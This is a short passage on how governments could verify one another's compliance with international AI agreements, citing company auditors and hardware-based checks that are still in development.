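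Governments would also need a way to check on one another. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an international agreement may be politically feasible only if each state can tell whether the others are complying. Methods for checking even a single company are still only proposals. Auditors inside companies may be enough to enforce limits within one country, according to the AI Futures Project, but an agreement between rival states would need more robust checks built into the hardware. Those checks are still being developed.
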